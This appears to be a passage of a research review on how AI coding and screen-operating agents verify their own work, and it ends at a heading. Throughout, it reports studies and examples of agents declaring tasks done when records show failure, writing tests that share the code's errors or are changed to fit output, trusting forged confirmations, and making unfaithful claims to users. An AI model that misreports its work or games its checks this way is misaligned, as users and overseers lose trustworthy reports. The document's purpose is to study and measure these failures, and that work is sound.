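Kimi K3 misread a parameter that controls how metal hardens as it deforms. Its program passed its own tests but failed four of the five independent checks. GPT-5.6 Luna's assertions were so loose that a program reporting no movement would have passed, and its solver failed all six independent checks. Non-independent verification appeared in every model's failed submissions, ranging from 16% of them for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43% for Kimi K3.

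The coverage figure needs some caution, because the judges saw the correct program and the checks that the submission had failed. A judge who knows these can easily conclude that the agent should have tested a distorted shape. Hindsight matters less for non-independent verification, since a judge can compare the formula in the test with the formula in the program. Hamdi and colleagues also labelled only failed submissions. The 677 correct programs may have had equally weak checks, so the table does not show how much a weak check raises the chance of failure.

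A generic check can also find a real error. Hamdi and colleagues had one agent write a program while another, the tester, wrote tests from the task description without seeing the source code and decided when to submit. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program for a rubber-like material that matched a known exact solution almost perfectly. GPT-6 Astra, the tester, tried other loads and shapes and found failures. It then moved the whole boundary by the same distance, which should have moved every interior point equally, but the program put one of them in the wrong place. Fable corrected two errors, and the final version passed all 27 of the tester's checks and the independent evaluation.

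With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Fable as tester, 79 of 85 programs were correct (92.9%). Working alone and without running any code, Astra got 82.4% right and Fable 87.1%. Hamdi and colleagues did not test either model running and revising its programs alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the separate tester.

### Stand-ins

Replacing part of a system with a stand-in, or mock, makes a test fast and repeatable, but the test then doesn't check the part that was replaced. An agent that misunderstands how an outside service responds may also build the same mistake into both the code and the mock.

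*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 projects. It counted a commit as adding a mock if the commit introduced a new name containing a word such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", or used certain mocking commands. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the others.

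Much of this gap may come from the kinds of projects that use agents. Within the same projects, the typical shares were 27% and 24% where agents were less active, a difference that Hora and Robbes call negligible. Where agents were more active, the shares were 36% and 28%, a difference they call small. They planted no faults, so their study cannot show whether the mocked tests caught fewer mistakes. They also do not distinguish mocks of outside services from mocks of the code that the test should exercise.

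### Confirmatory self-testing

An agent can also choose a real case and work out the right answer, yet miss its mistake because the mistake doesn't affect that case. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this confirmatory self-testing in *VerifierBench*. They asked agents to write verifiers, programs that accept valid solutions to a task and reject invalid ones. The code being tested is therefore a checker, and one mistake it can make is to reject valid solutions.

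In one example, GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier for repairs to a Django bug involving references between database queries. The verifier rejected any repair that edited an `__init__.py` file, although the task allowed such edits. To test the verifier, the agent made a valid repair in `query.py`. The agent fixed several technical problems until the verifier accepted this repair and rejected an invalid one. But the benchmark's four valid repairs all edited an `__init__.py` file, so the verifier rejected them before running any code.

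The agent's test took work to set up, but it would have passed whether or not the verifier contained the unjustified rule. More repairs to `query.py` would also have passed. Testing invalid repairs would not have helped, because a verifier can reject an invalid repair for the wrong reason. The agent needed to test a valid repair in a different kind of file.

The full benchmark has 222 tasks with 4,993 hidden cases. Across 19 models in a common harness, the verifiers accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. For the nine models whose records Yin and colleagues analyzed task by task, verifiers that rejected every hidden case produced at least 87.9% of the wrong rejections. Such a verifier would pass any self-test containing only invalid solutions.

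Yin and colleagues traced wrong rejections to unjustified rules in 16 verifiers, all written by GPT-6 Astra. For eight of them, the agent had tested only solutions that the rule allowed. For the other eight, no valid solution had passed before the agent submitted, and the agent said so in its final message. The researchers chose these verifiers to explain known failures, so the even split does not show how common either problem is.

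### How many planted faults agents catch

Researchers can measure the strength of a test suite by planting faults in a correct program and counting how many the suite catches. *SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) planted 2,636 faults in 800 repair tasks and tested seven models from 2025. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tests from scratch for the 500 Python tasks, its tests caught 63.7% of the faults when it ran in mini-SWE-agent and 71.7% when it ran in Claude Code. DeepSeek-V3.1's tests caught 36.2% and 39.1%, respectively. Both models did better when they could improve an existing suite.

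On average, the models caught 71.0% of faults generated by simple rules and 39.8% of the more realistic ones made by an agent. Sun and colleagues kept only faults that more than three of ten model-written test suites had missed, which makes the benchmark harder than a random sample of mistakes.

The scores may be too generous in another respect. The detection rate does not require a suite to accept the correct program, so a suite that rejects everything would catch every fault. A stricter measure counts only suites that fail on the original bug and pass on the developers' fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote such a suite for 29.8% of the Python tasks when run in mini-SWE-agent and 40.4% when run in Claude Code.

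In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by discarding any test that fails on the correct program. They gave agents detailed specifications of 165 command-line applications and asked for complete test suites. Each application has about 74 faulty versions, each breaking one requirement. In a separate exercise, the same models built the applications from the same specifications.

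| Model | Tests that accept the correct program | Planted faults caught | Reference tests that the model's own program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

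The agents mostly failed to try the cases that would have exposed a fault. For example, one faulty search tool ignored every file after the first. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with a single file and missed the fault, while Claude Opus 5 used two files and caught it. Wrong expected values cannot explain the low scores, because most of the tests expected the right answers. When Sol also received a working copy of the program, which could supply correct answers, its share of valid tests rose to 98.4%, but it caught only 38.1% of the faults.

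Some tests also missed faults because their assertions were too loose. Another faulty version wrote a script for the wrong command shell. Claude Opus 5's test requested the right script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands, so the wrong script passed.

GPT-5.6 Luna comes last here, although it ranked third of 15 models at writing finite element tests. The reason may be that Hamdi and colleagues told the models which behaviour each test should cover, whereas Egashira and colleagues left them to choose from a whole specification.

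Combining test suites from several models helped only a little. Claude Opus 5's suite alone caught 54% of all the planted faults, and adding those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised this to 59%, so all three missed the other 41%.

These percentages are the chance of catching a single fault, not a typical wrong program. Egashira and colleagues designed each fault to be narrow, and 73% of the faults fail exactly one reference test. A real program may contain several faults, and a suite needs to catch only one to show that the program is wrong. If a suite catches 38% of single faults and a program contains three independent ones, it will catch at least one of them 76% of the time. Extra faults would raise that chance less if they came from the same misreading, because they would not be independent.

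### Whether "perfunctory" is the right word

Of these tests, the ones whose expected value the agent copied from the program's output are closest to the everyday meaning of "perfunctory", because they take almost no thought to write. A reader can spot the copying in a transcript if the value appears in the program's output before it appears in the test.

"Perfunctory" is a poor description of tests that share the code's misreading of the request. An agent may work out every expected value by hand and still be wrong because it misunderstood what was asked. *Who Verifies the Builder?* points out that this requires no optimization pressure, so it could happen even if nothing had rewarded the agent for passing its tests. "Non-independent" is more accurate and doesn't suggest laziness.

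Judged by pass rates, a test that shares the code's misreading is still perfunctory, but only for that misreading. The same suite may be very good at catching other errors, such as a dropped minus sign or a loop that stops too early.

The cause of a weak test also affects what might fix it. More effort may help an agent that has overlooked cases. On *TestSuiteBench*, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from the lowest setting tested to the highest increased the share of faults caught from 31.3% to 46.5%. But if the agent has made a wrong assumption, more effort may only produce more tests that share it. On *VerifierBench*, higher effort changed GPT-6 Astra's overall score by only +0.5 points in one harness and −1.3 in another. The high-effort runs often used up their limit of 20 executions before they had finished testing, which makes this comparison less reliable.

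## Weak checks by computer-use agents

A self-test can call the code directly and compare its output with the correct answer. An agent that operates a finished program through the screen usually cannot call the code. It has to judge from the display whether its clicks had the intended effect, and the display often looks the same whether they did or not.

How much an agent can see after each action depends on its harness. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested two common arrangements. The text-based agents received the web page's address, a list of its elements, the previous action and any error that action caused. The screenshot-only agents received just a screenshot and the user's instruction, so they learned of an error only if the page displayed it.

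The record of an action describes what the harness did, which may differ from how the program responded. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to send a greeting through WhatsApp. The agent typed the message and clicked where the screenshot showed the send button. But its own transparent status window lay on top of the button and received the click, so the message was never sent.

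Some harnesses add to the confusion by reporting success too early. Skyvern, a web agent, returns `completed=True` immediately after a browser action, without looking at the page again. cua reports that a key press succeeded before the screen has changed, so the next screenshot still shows the old state. Shao and colleagues confirmed 335 defects in 40 applications where an agent's view of the task did not match the real interface, and 119 of them caused wrong results without any crash or error. These figures count defects rather than failed runs, so they don't show how often users meet the problem.

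Agents that send requests directly to a service instead of clicking have the same problem. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) asked seven models to copy a file to another storage site and confirm that it had arrived. Some models gave the site's display name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the request and reported no error, but nothing changed at the target site. Of 56 runs without a planted fault, 23 missed the 30-second deadline.

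### A meeting in the wrong calendar

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a budget review to the work calendar for Thursday 12 March 2026 at 15:00. The program shows the Work and Personal accounts in the same weekly view. New entries go to Personal unless the user picks Work from a menu on the form. The agent fills in the title and time, overlooks the menu and clicks Save. The form stays open in a side panel.

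The table compares this outcome with a correct entry and with one that the server refused to store:

| Check | Saved to Work | Saved to Personal | Not saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the click | "Clicked" | "Clicked" | "Clicked" |
| Confirmation message | "Event saved" | "Event saved" | None |
| Screenshot of Thursday morning | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| Screenshot of Thursday afternoon | Entry | Entry | No entry |
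| Title and time on the open form | As typed | As typed | As typed |
| Entry reopened after reloading the program | Account: Work | Account: Personal | Not found |

When an agent clicks to save an entry, the entry may be saved to the right account, saved to the wrong one, or not saved at all. The record of the click is the same in all three cases, so it is not evidence that the entry is right. The confirmation message is a good check on whether the program saved something, but a perfunctory one on the choice of account. If 800 of 1,000 entries are right, 150 go to the wrong account and 50 are never saved, the message appears 950 times and raises confidence that an entry is right only from 80% to 84%. Reopening each entry and reading its account identifies exactly the 800 right ones.

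The screenshot of Thursday morning can't show the entry because the view stops before 15:00. Real agents also look at the wrong part of a page. Shao and colleagues describe a web agent that needed a table column named "topics", which lay beyond the right edge of the view. Instead of scrolling sideways, the agent repeatedly concluded that nothing matched and gave up. The afternoon screenshot of the calendar does show the entry, but alongside entries from both accounts. An agent might still notice the mistake if the program gives each account its own colour, or it could hide the Personal account and see whether the entry disappears.

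Reading the open form can catch typing errors, such as the spaces that one desktop agent's harness dropped when typing quickly. The form's account menu also reads "Personal", so an agent that checked that line would find its mistake without reopening anything. But the form cannot show whether the server stored the entry, because the typed values remain there either way.

Reloading matters because some programs display a change before the server has accepted it. But an agent can also check too soon. In the file-copying experiment, a copy could take some time to appear at the other site even when nothing was wrong, so Orzechowski and colleagues had their checking program look for it every three seconds until the deadline. An agent that checked only once, immediately, might have mistaken the delay for a failure.

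A screenshot can show a change without showing whether it will last. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) describes a model that judged whether another agent had flipped an image in GIMP, an image editor. The judge found the flip in the program's edit history and accepted the work, although the save dialog was still open and the task required a saved file. The instruction did not explicitly mention saving, so the judge partly misunderstood the task. As with the files discussed earlier, whether a check is sufficient depends on the request. If the user had asked only to see the image flipped on the screen, a screenshot would have been enough.

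### False confirmation messages

The best evidence on confirmation messages comes from Yin, Guan and colleagues. They built 519 tasks on their own copies of seven kinds of website, including an email service, a shop and a patient portal. Each agent attempted every task once on the normal site and once with a planted difficulty that a competent user could notice and get around. A program graded each attempt by comparing the site's stored records with the changes the task required, regardless of what the page displayed or the agent claimed.

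One family of difficulties intercepts the agent's request and returns a forged success response, leaving the server unchanged. Across 504 runs with this difficulty, six text-based agents failed 70% of the time, with individual failure rates from 62% to 94%. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to the shop. It submitted the return, received the forged response and declared the task finished at its fifth step without opening the order to check its status. It completed the same task on the normal site.

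The forged responses did not cause all of these failures, since the same six agents failed about 44% of all tasks on the normal sites. A fairer comparison is the agents' average pass rate on tasks where the planted difficulty, such as a save that silently failed, mainly called for checking the result. That rate fell from 68% to 35%. The difficulties affected people less. Across all types of difficulty, human volunteers' first-attempt pass rate fell 10 points on a sample of 140 tasks, from 76.4% to 66.4%, while the six agents lost an average of 22.9 points on the full set.

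Trusting a confirmation message can be reasonable. Most programs show one only after a successful save, and few people reopen every email they send. The experiment made the message false in every affected run, so it measures how agents handle a false message, not how often they would encounter one. Whether a second look is worth the time also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Opening an order takes a few seconds, which seems worthwhile before telling a customer that the return is on its way.

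### Advani's study of false success

False reports are easier to detect when agents use application calls, because a program can check the resulting records. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies two such benchmarks, neither of which involves screens. It calls a run a "false success" when the agent reports that it completed the task but the records show that it did not.

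In tau2-bench, agents handle customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company by talking to a simulated customer and changing records through tool calls. Advani collected 9,876 published runs by eight models, and 1,730 of them had failed. A program searched the agent's last message in each failed run for claims of completion, such as "all set", and for admissions of failure, such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. Runs with only claims were labeled false successes, runs with only admissions were labeled honest failures, and the rest were labeled ambiguous. In a sample of 200 runs, these labels matched a human reader's 91.5% of the time.

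| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The rate also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In the Qwen model's reasoning, Advani found arguments that the requested action should have succeeded rather than checks of the records, which is the same mistake as assuming that a click had its intended effect.

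In the telecom domain, the simulated customer can also act on the system and see whether a repair worked, which may discourage false claims. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because it rests on one domain with 15 false successes. The search phrases may also explain part of the gap, since several are about refunds, bookings and orders, which rarely come up in telecom support.

In the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents work with personal apps for email, payments, shopping and music. They end by recording "success" or "fail" in a database, which avoids the problem of interpreting messages. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they always recorded success when they finished. Agents with the other two designs recorded a status in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of those runs (75.8%) they recorded "success".

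That percentage excludes another 1,042 runs by the same two designs that stopped without recording anything. Including them as failures would lower the rate to 49%. The agents recorded success 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those reports (71%) were false, a figure that doesn't depend on whether the extra runs are counted. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-Coder, so newer ones may do better.

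False successes in AppWorld typically involved many calls that read data, such as repeated requests for a list of payments, and few that changed anything. But an agent can discover a missing payment from such a list only if it looks for that payment after trying to make it.

### Failed runs that end with "done"

Three benchmarks that use screens also record how often a failed run ended with the agent declaring the task complete:

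| Benchmark and agents | How the researchers labelled runs | Failed runs declared complete with work missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yin, Guan and colleagues, six text-based agents | Fixed rules | 75% of 1,841 |
| Yin, Guan and colleagues, three screenshot-only agents | Fixed rules | 42% of 1,196 |
| DevicesWorld, five agents | How the run ended | 58.3% |
| ParaGUIBench, one team of agents | By hand | 89% of 125 |

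The screenshot-only agents have a lower rate because they more often got stuck repeating an action and never reached the end. They declared only 38% to 51% of their runs finished, depending on the model, and 65% to 94% of those runs had failed. All the runs in the first two rows include a planted difficulty. The figures leave out 432 failed runs that matched none of the rules.

*DevicesWorld* (2026) gives agents tasks that span phones, Linux computers and smart-home devices. No agent completed more than 12.5% of them. GPT-5.5 ended 75.0% of its failed runs by declaring the task complete, compared with 38.1% for Qwen3.7-Plus, which more often ran out of steps or time. Agents see the state of a smart-home device only if they request it, so an agent that switches on a lamp and moves on has only its own command as evidence that the lamp is on.

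*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) introduces ParaGUIBench and tests a planner that divides a task among up to five workers. Each worker operates its own screen and returns a written summary. The planner never sees the screens, so it relies on these confirmation messages from models that may be mistaken. In one run, a worker tried to select spreadsheet cells but moved them instead. It noticed and recovered, but the file it saved was still wrong. All four workers reported success and the planner answered "Done", but the grader rejected the files.

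The team failed 125 of 233 tasks but reported success on 111 of those failures. The researchers traced 59 of these false reports to a worker's mistake, such as a misread value or a misplaced click, 20 to a poor division of the task and 13 to errors in combining the results. They labelled only the remaining 19 as premature claims of success. A good final check might have caught many of the 111, but a false report does not show whether the agent checked badly, did not check at all or misread the result of a good check.

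*Screenshots Are Not State* (Abrich, 2026) reports even higher rates on small samples. On 44 tasks in business web applications, 95.5% of runs ended in a silent error, such as reporting completion when a form was never submitted or a rule was broken. A wrapper that checked only steps that changed stored data or fell under a rule cut this to 27.3%. The share of tasks completed within the rules rose only from 4.5% to 6.8%, so most of the gain came from fewer false reports rather than more finished work. Other groups would need to repeat the test on more tasks, since the sample is small and Abrich's company, OpenAdapt.AI, develops screen-automation software.

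### Which patterns researchers have counted

Researchers have counted false declarations of completion in several settings, but they have mostly not counted the checks behind them. The forged responses provide the only direct test here of what happens when a confirmation message is false. Yin, Guan and colleagues also labelled 1,454 failed runs "misleading success". A run received this label if a required change was missing, the agent declared the task finished, and its final reasoning contained a word such as "saved", "completed" or "done". An agent could easily meet those conditions without ever seeing a confirmation message, so the figure is not a count of agents deceived by such messages.

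Evidence that agents take uninformative screenshots, values left on a form or clicks as results comes mainly from examples. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) describes agents that trusted visible feedback and stopped without confirming that the program had saved their work. Its classification of 80 failed screen-based runs by GPT-5.4 includes these cases in two broader groups, difficulty finding controls (38.7%) and errors in carrying out the steps (61.3%). *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) uses finer labels for failed runs, including answers given too early and clicks that leave the page unchanged. Such a click is not in itself a weak check, because the agent may notice and try again.

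*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) measured how much of agents' work goes to checking, using 108 desktop tasks that would take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. It divided the transcripts into five-step stretches and found that verification was the main activity in 9.8% of them, compared with 15.5% for working out what was on the screen. Recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of any model's activity. These shares measure effort, not whether the checks could have exposed a mistake. In one task, an agent read the rules for an expense claim, compared the charges with bank records and submitted the form, but the claim still had errors in its details and attachments.

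## How common each kind of weak check is

Researchers have counted several kinds of weak check by coding agents. The table lists these counts by share, including some from earlier sections.

| Weak check | Count | Share | Counted among | How researchers identified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing a failing test without running it on the starting code | 298 of 367 | 81% | Stages that ended on a failing self-test | Three language models, *FeatureArc* |
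| Running a test command that ran no tests | 64 of 80 | 80% | Runs on one project with outdated instructions | Command output, Mehtiyev and colleagues |
| Leaving out cases that mattered | 182 of 249 | 73% | Wrong finite element programs | Language models, Hamdi and colleagues |
| Relying on generic consistency checks | 175 of 249 | 70% | Wrong finite element programs | Language models, Hamdi and colleagues |
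| Ending on a pass of the project's own suite | 93 of 184 | 51% | Wrong submissions that followed a passing test and a claim of success | Text-matching rules, *BOBA* |
| Running an existing test that also passes on the original bug | 1,141 of 2,548 | 45% | Passing runs of existing tests | Replay on three versions of the code, Xu and Wu |
| Claiming a complete review with files unopened | 409 of 1,140 | 36% | File reviews | A program and a language model, Smyth and colleagues |
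| Testing with the code's own mistake | 71 of 249 | 29% | Wrong finite element programs | Language models, Hamdi and colleagues |
| Taking an edit or partial check as proof that something works | 56 of 339 | 17% | Claims that agents later admitted were wrong or unsupported | Two researchers, Yang and colleagues |
| Changing a test to fit the output | 30 of 249 | 12% | Wrong finite element programs | Language models, Hamdi and colleagues |
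| Testing a simulation of the code under repair | 5 of 2,283 | 0.2% | Submissions | Search, then confirmation, Gao |

The order of the rows is only a rough guide to which weak checks are most common. The 80% for commands that ran no tests comes from a single project whose instructions named a folder that no longer contained the tests. Dismissed failures have the highest share, but few stages ended on a failing test, so the 298 dismissals make up only 11% of all 2,630 stages.

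The counts support a rough ranking for coding agents. Agents often run existing tests that cannot detect the bug, or write their own tests that leave out important cases. Tests that share the code's mistake seem less common, and agents rarely test a simulation or change a test to fit the output. Nobody has counted how often agents rely on a file's presence or a fixed success message, so these checks could rank anywhere.

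### Why the shares cannot be added

The 45% for existing tests and the 29% for tests that share a mistake can't be added to get a total share of weak checks, because Xu and Wu counted individual checks, many of which may come from the same session, while Hamdi and colleagues counted programs.

The categories also overlap. Hamdi and colleagues' judges applied six labels a total of 484 times to 249 programs, almost two per program, so the shares add up to 194%.

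Several rows also include only work that turned out to be wrong. For example, the share of all 926 finite element submissions with inadequate coverage could be anywhere from 20% (182/926) to 93% (859/926), depending on how many of the 677 correct programs also had inadequate coverage.

### Twenty requests in a row

The largest study of what agents do before submitting wrong work is *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by Cuadron and Gupta of Amazon. They cut the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. Each request corresponds to a change the project's developers made, and it was included only if the tests the developers added fail before the change and pass after it. A language model wrote each request's specification from those tests, and models from three families had to accept the wording.

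Ten models attempted every chain eight times in mini-SWE-agent. The agent receives one request at a time, in a fresh conversation, and builds on the code it left after the previous request. After each submission, a separate grader runs the hidden tests for all the requests so far. The agent never learns the result and receives the next request regardless. A submission that fails the hidden tests for its own request is a "silent miss".

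Agents introduced a new failure, either a silent miss or a break in something that had worked, in 8.6% of requests. Even a low failure rate adds up over a chain of requests. An agent with a 4.6% chance of making its first mistake at each request has a 39% chance (0.954²⁰) of getting through twenty requests without a mistake, which matches the average across the ten models. Agents finished more chains than that, 51%, with every hidden test passing because they sometimes repaired earlier damage.

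Undetected mistakes also make later requests harder. Kimi K3 failed the next request 25.0% of the time when it built on one of its own undetected mistakes, but 5.6% of the time when it attempted the same requests on the developers' code. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 21.8% and 13.1%, a gap that could be due to chance. When their earlier work had passed the hidden tests, agents did almost as well on their own code as on the developers', so the harm seems to come from the undetected mistakes and not from model-written code in general.

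Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the failures. Of 4,787 failed requests, one language model flagged 1,733 as suspicious or unexplained, and a second model reran them. The second model attributed 795 failures, 17% of the total, to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it.

### What agents ran before a silent miss

Agents in *BOBA* ran tests before 97% of their 55,487 submissions. Submissions that followed a passing test run failed 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions, and they made up 59% of all failures.

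Cuadron and Gupta sampled 60 silent misses and 60 accepted submissions from each of five models. The sample comes from earlier runs, in which one conversation covered a whole chain and the chain stopped at its first failed request. Text-matching rules labelled the agents' commands, the output and the closing messages. Each cell below gives the percentage for misses, then for accepted submissions.

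| What the agent did | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the project's suite | 73.3 / 58.3 | 91.7 / 90.0 | 85.0 / 83.3 | 86.7 / 88.3 | 88.3 / 80.0 | 85.0 / 80.0 |
| Wrote a test | 26.7 / 5.0 | 6.7 / 0.0 | 25.0 / 15.0 | 13.3 / 15.0 | 36.7 / 15.0 | 21.7 / 10.0 |
| Saw a failure | 56.7 / 41.7 | 90.0 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 65.0 | 80.0 / 61.7 | 81.7 / 65.0 | 76.7 / 62.3 |
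| Passed its last test run | 71.7 / 68.3 | 78.3 / 65.0 | 66.7 / 65.0 | 95.0 / 91.7 | 78.3 / 75.0 | 78.0 / 73.0 |
| Claimed success | 65.0 / 26.7 | 98.3 / 96.7 | 96.7 / 98.3 | 40.0 / 35.0 | 96.7 / 91.7 | 79.3 / 69.7 |
| Passed its last run, then claimed success | 46.7 / 20.0 | 76.7 / 61.7 | 66.7 / 65.0 | 40.0 / 31.7 | 76.7 / 70.0 | 61.3 / 49.7 |

The agents ran the project's test suite slightly more often before wrong submissions than before accepted ones, and they wrote tests about twice as often, so skipped testing does not explain the wrong submissions. The pattern is probably due to harder requests leading to both more testing and more mistakes.

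In 184 of the 300 misses, the last test run passed and the agent then claimed success. In 93 of these false greens, the last run was the project's own suite, and in the other 91 it was the agent's own script or a selection of tests. The labels are approximate. When Cuadron and Gupta independently implemented the rules a second time, false greens made up 56.3% of misses instead of 61.3%. The number of success claims also depends on whether a model writes a closing message, which may explain GPT-5.6 Sol's low figures.

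The project's test suite is a weaker check in *BOBA* than usual because the hidden tests for earlier requests are never added to the project. In ordinary development, the tests for one change usually stay in the suite and can catch later changes that break it.

For example, in one chain from cleo, a library for building command-line programs, the eighth request asked for three decorators, labels that a programmer puts above a function, in this case to register it as a command. GPT-5.6 Sol built them correctly. The ninth request asked for a way to combine all three on one function. In its fresh conversation, the agent saw that the decorators came from the latest commit and concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. It rewrote two of them, saw all 41 application tests pass and submitted. The hidden test for the new request passed, but two hidden tests for the eighth request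 failed because the rewritten decorators no longer registered a command when used alone, a use that no test available to the agent covered.

### Asking another model to review

If agents' own tests miss so much, a second agent could review the work. Cuadron and Gupta gave each of the ten models 2,180 finished implementations to accept or reject. Half were wrong, and each wrong one had a correct counterpart that the same model had written for the same request.

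The reviewers were right 53% of the time. Half of the implementations were correct, so the reviewers accepted correct ones only about six percentage points more often than wrong ones. The four Claude models, the two GLM models and Kimi K3 were lenient, accepting 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were strict, rejecting 41% to 58% of the correct ones. An acceptance from a lenient reviewer is close to a perfunctory check, while the strict reviewers would send a lot of correct work back for repair.

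This is a hard test for reviewers. The agents that wrote the wrong implementations in the sample had already missed the errors, often after a passing test, so the obvious mistakes were probably gone.

### One message from outside

An outside check helped much more. In another run of all 280 chains, it raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. If an agent's work failed a hidden test, the agent received a message before the next request with the words "External verification of your previous submission failed" and an instruction to fix the work, but no description of the fault. The agent had one chance to make the repair, in a fresh conversation.

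| Model | Chains completed without the message | Chains completed with it | Chains in which a working test broke, without the message | Same, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7% | 69.6% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.8% | 63.9% | 42.1% | 46.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 67.1% | 31.1% | 34.3% |
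| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.9% | 52.9% | 37.1% | 45.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% | 46.8% | 43.2% | 47.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.4% | 52.5% | 44.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 44.6% | 41.1% | 50.0% |

The gain ranges from 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22 for GLM-5.3. It is clearly larger than chance would explain for seven of the ten models, but not for the three GPT models. The repairs also broke some working tests, because the agent had to change code it no longer remembered writing. The share of chains with such a break rose for every model, by 3 to 9 points.

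The message contained no technical information, so agents that made a repair after receiving it were able to find the mistake on their own. They had not necessarily been careless before, because they learned from the message which submissions were worth the effort. More than nine in ten submissions introduce no new failure, so an agent that searched each one as hard as it searches after a rejection would usually find nothing.

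Naming the failing tests in the message helped further. Claude Opus 5.5 then repaired 44.5% of its misses in one round, compared with 16.8% after one round of the bare message and 28.8% after up to four. A person who tries out the result could often supply such details, though less reliably than the hidden tests. Mistaken complaints may do little harm if they are rare. In an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in continuous conversations, wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the share of completed chains by at most two points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the gain.

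### Unfaithful reports in real use

Benchmarks give agents unusual tasks, so it helps to look at how agents behave when developers use them for their own work. The main source is *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of about 6,000 coding sessions from open-source developers. It includes more than 63,000 user prompts and the full record of each agent's actions.

Yang and colleagues used the collection to study unfaithful reports, meaning reports with at least one claim about the agent's work that is false or goes beyond what the transcript supports. They drew two separate samples, and it is important not to mix them up. For the first, they looked for cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Two of the researchers sorted 339 such claims into four categories and eleven subtypes:

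| Category | Claims | Share | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | Incomplete work called complete (110), a promised condition not handled (71), an edit or partial check taken as proof (56) |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | Check results (21), actions (13), quantities (11) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | Unsupported causes (25), incorrect rules (17) |
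| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | Wrong object (13), wrong version (12), wrong source (3) |

The categories add up to more than 339 because some claims belong to several.

Overstated success often follows real work. In one session, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see them all. But the page still requested 100 results at a time, which overrode the new default. In another session, a server lacked some database tables, and the agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them. It reported that the tables would now exist, but the routine discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

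The second session belongs to the subtype of overstated success closest to a perfunctory check, in which the agent treats an edit or a partial check as proof that something works. The other two subtypes do not require a weak check, since an agent can call unfinished work complete without checking it at all.

Misattributed evidence is a real result that applies to something other than the work being checked. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but it was still running an older version, and the new one had not started. The health check would have passed whether or not the fix worked, so it was a perfunctory check of the fix. Another agent reported that its fix was already in a pull request, but that pull request had been merged more than an hour before the fix existed. Comparing the version numbers or times would have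 exposed both mistakes.

For the second sample, Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random, took one report from each where possible, and kept 435 reports. One researcher compared the reports with the transcripts, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more.

A report can make many claims, so the share of claims that are false or unsupported is much lower than 37%. The 162 reports contain at least 62 + 2 × 43 + 3 × 57 = 319 such claims. A related test on 409 of the 435 reports found about 5.8 claims per report with a definite label. At that rate, all 435 would contain about 2,500 claims, of which roughly one in eight or more would be false or unsupported.

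The 37% does not measure how often agents check badly, because a false report is a different fault from a weak check. The categories come from the admitted cases, so multiplying 37% by 69% would not give a valid estimate of how many ordinary reports overstate success. Users probably notice a broken feature sooner than they notice a wrong explanation of why a feature now works.

### Why estimates range from 37% to 2%

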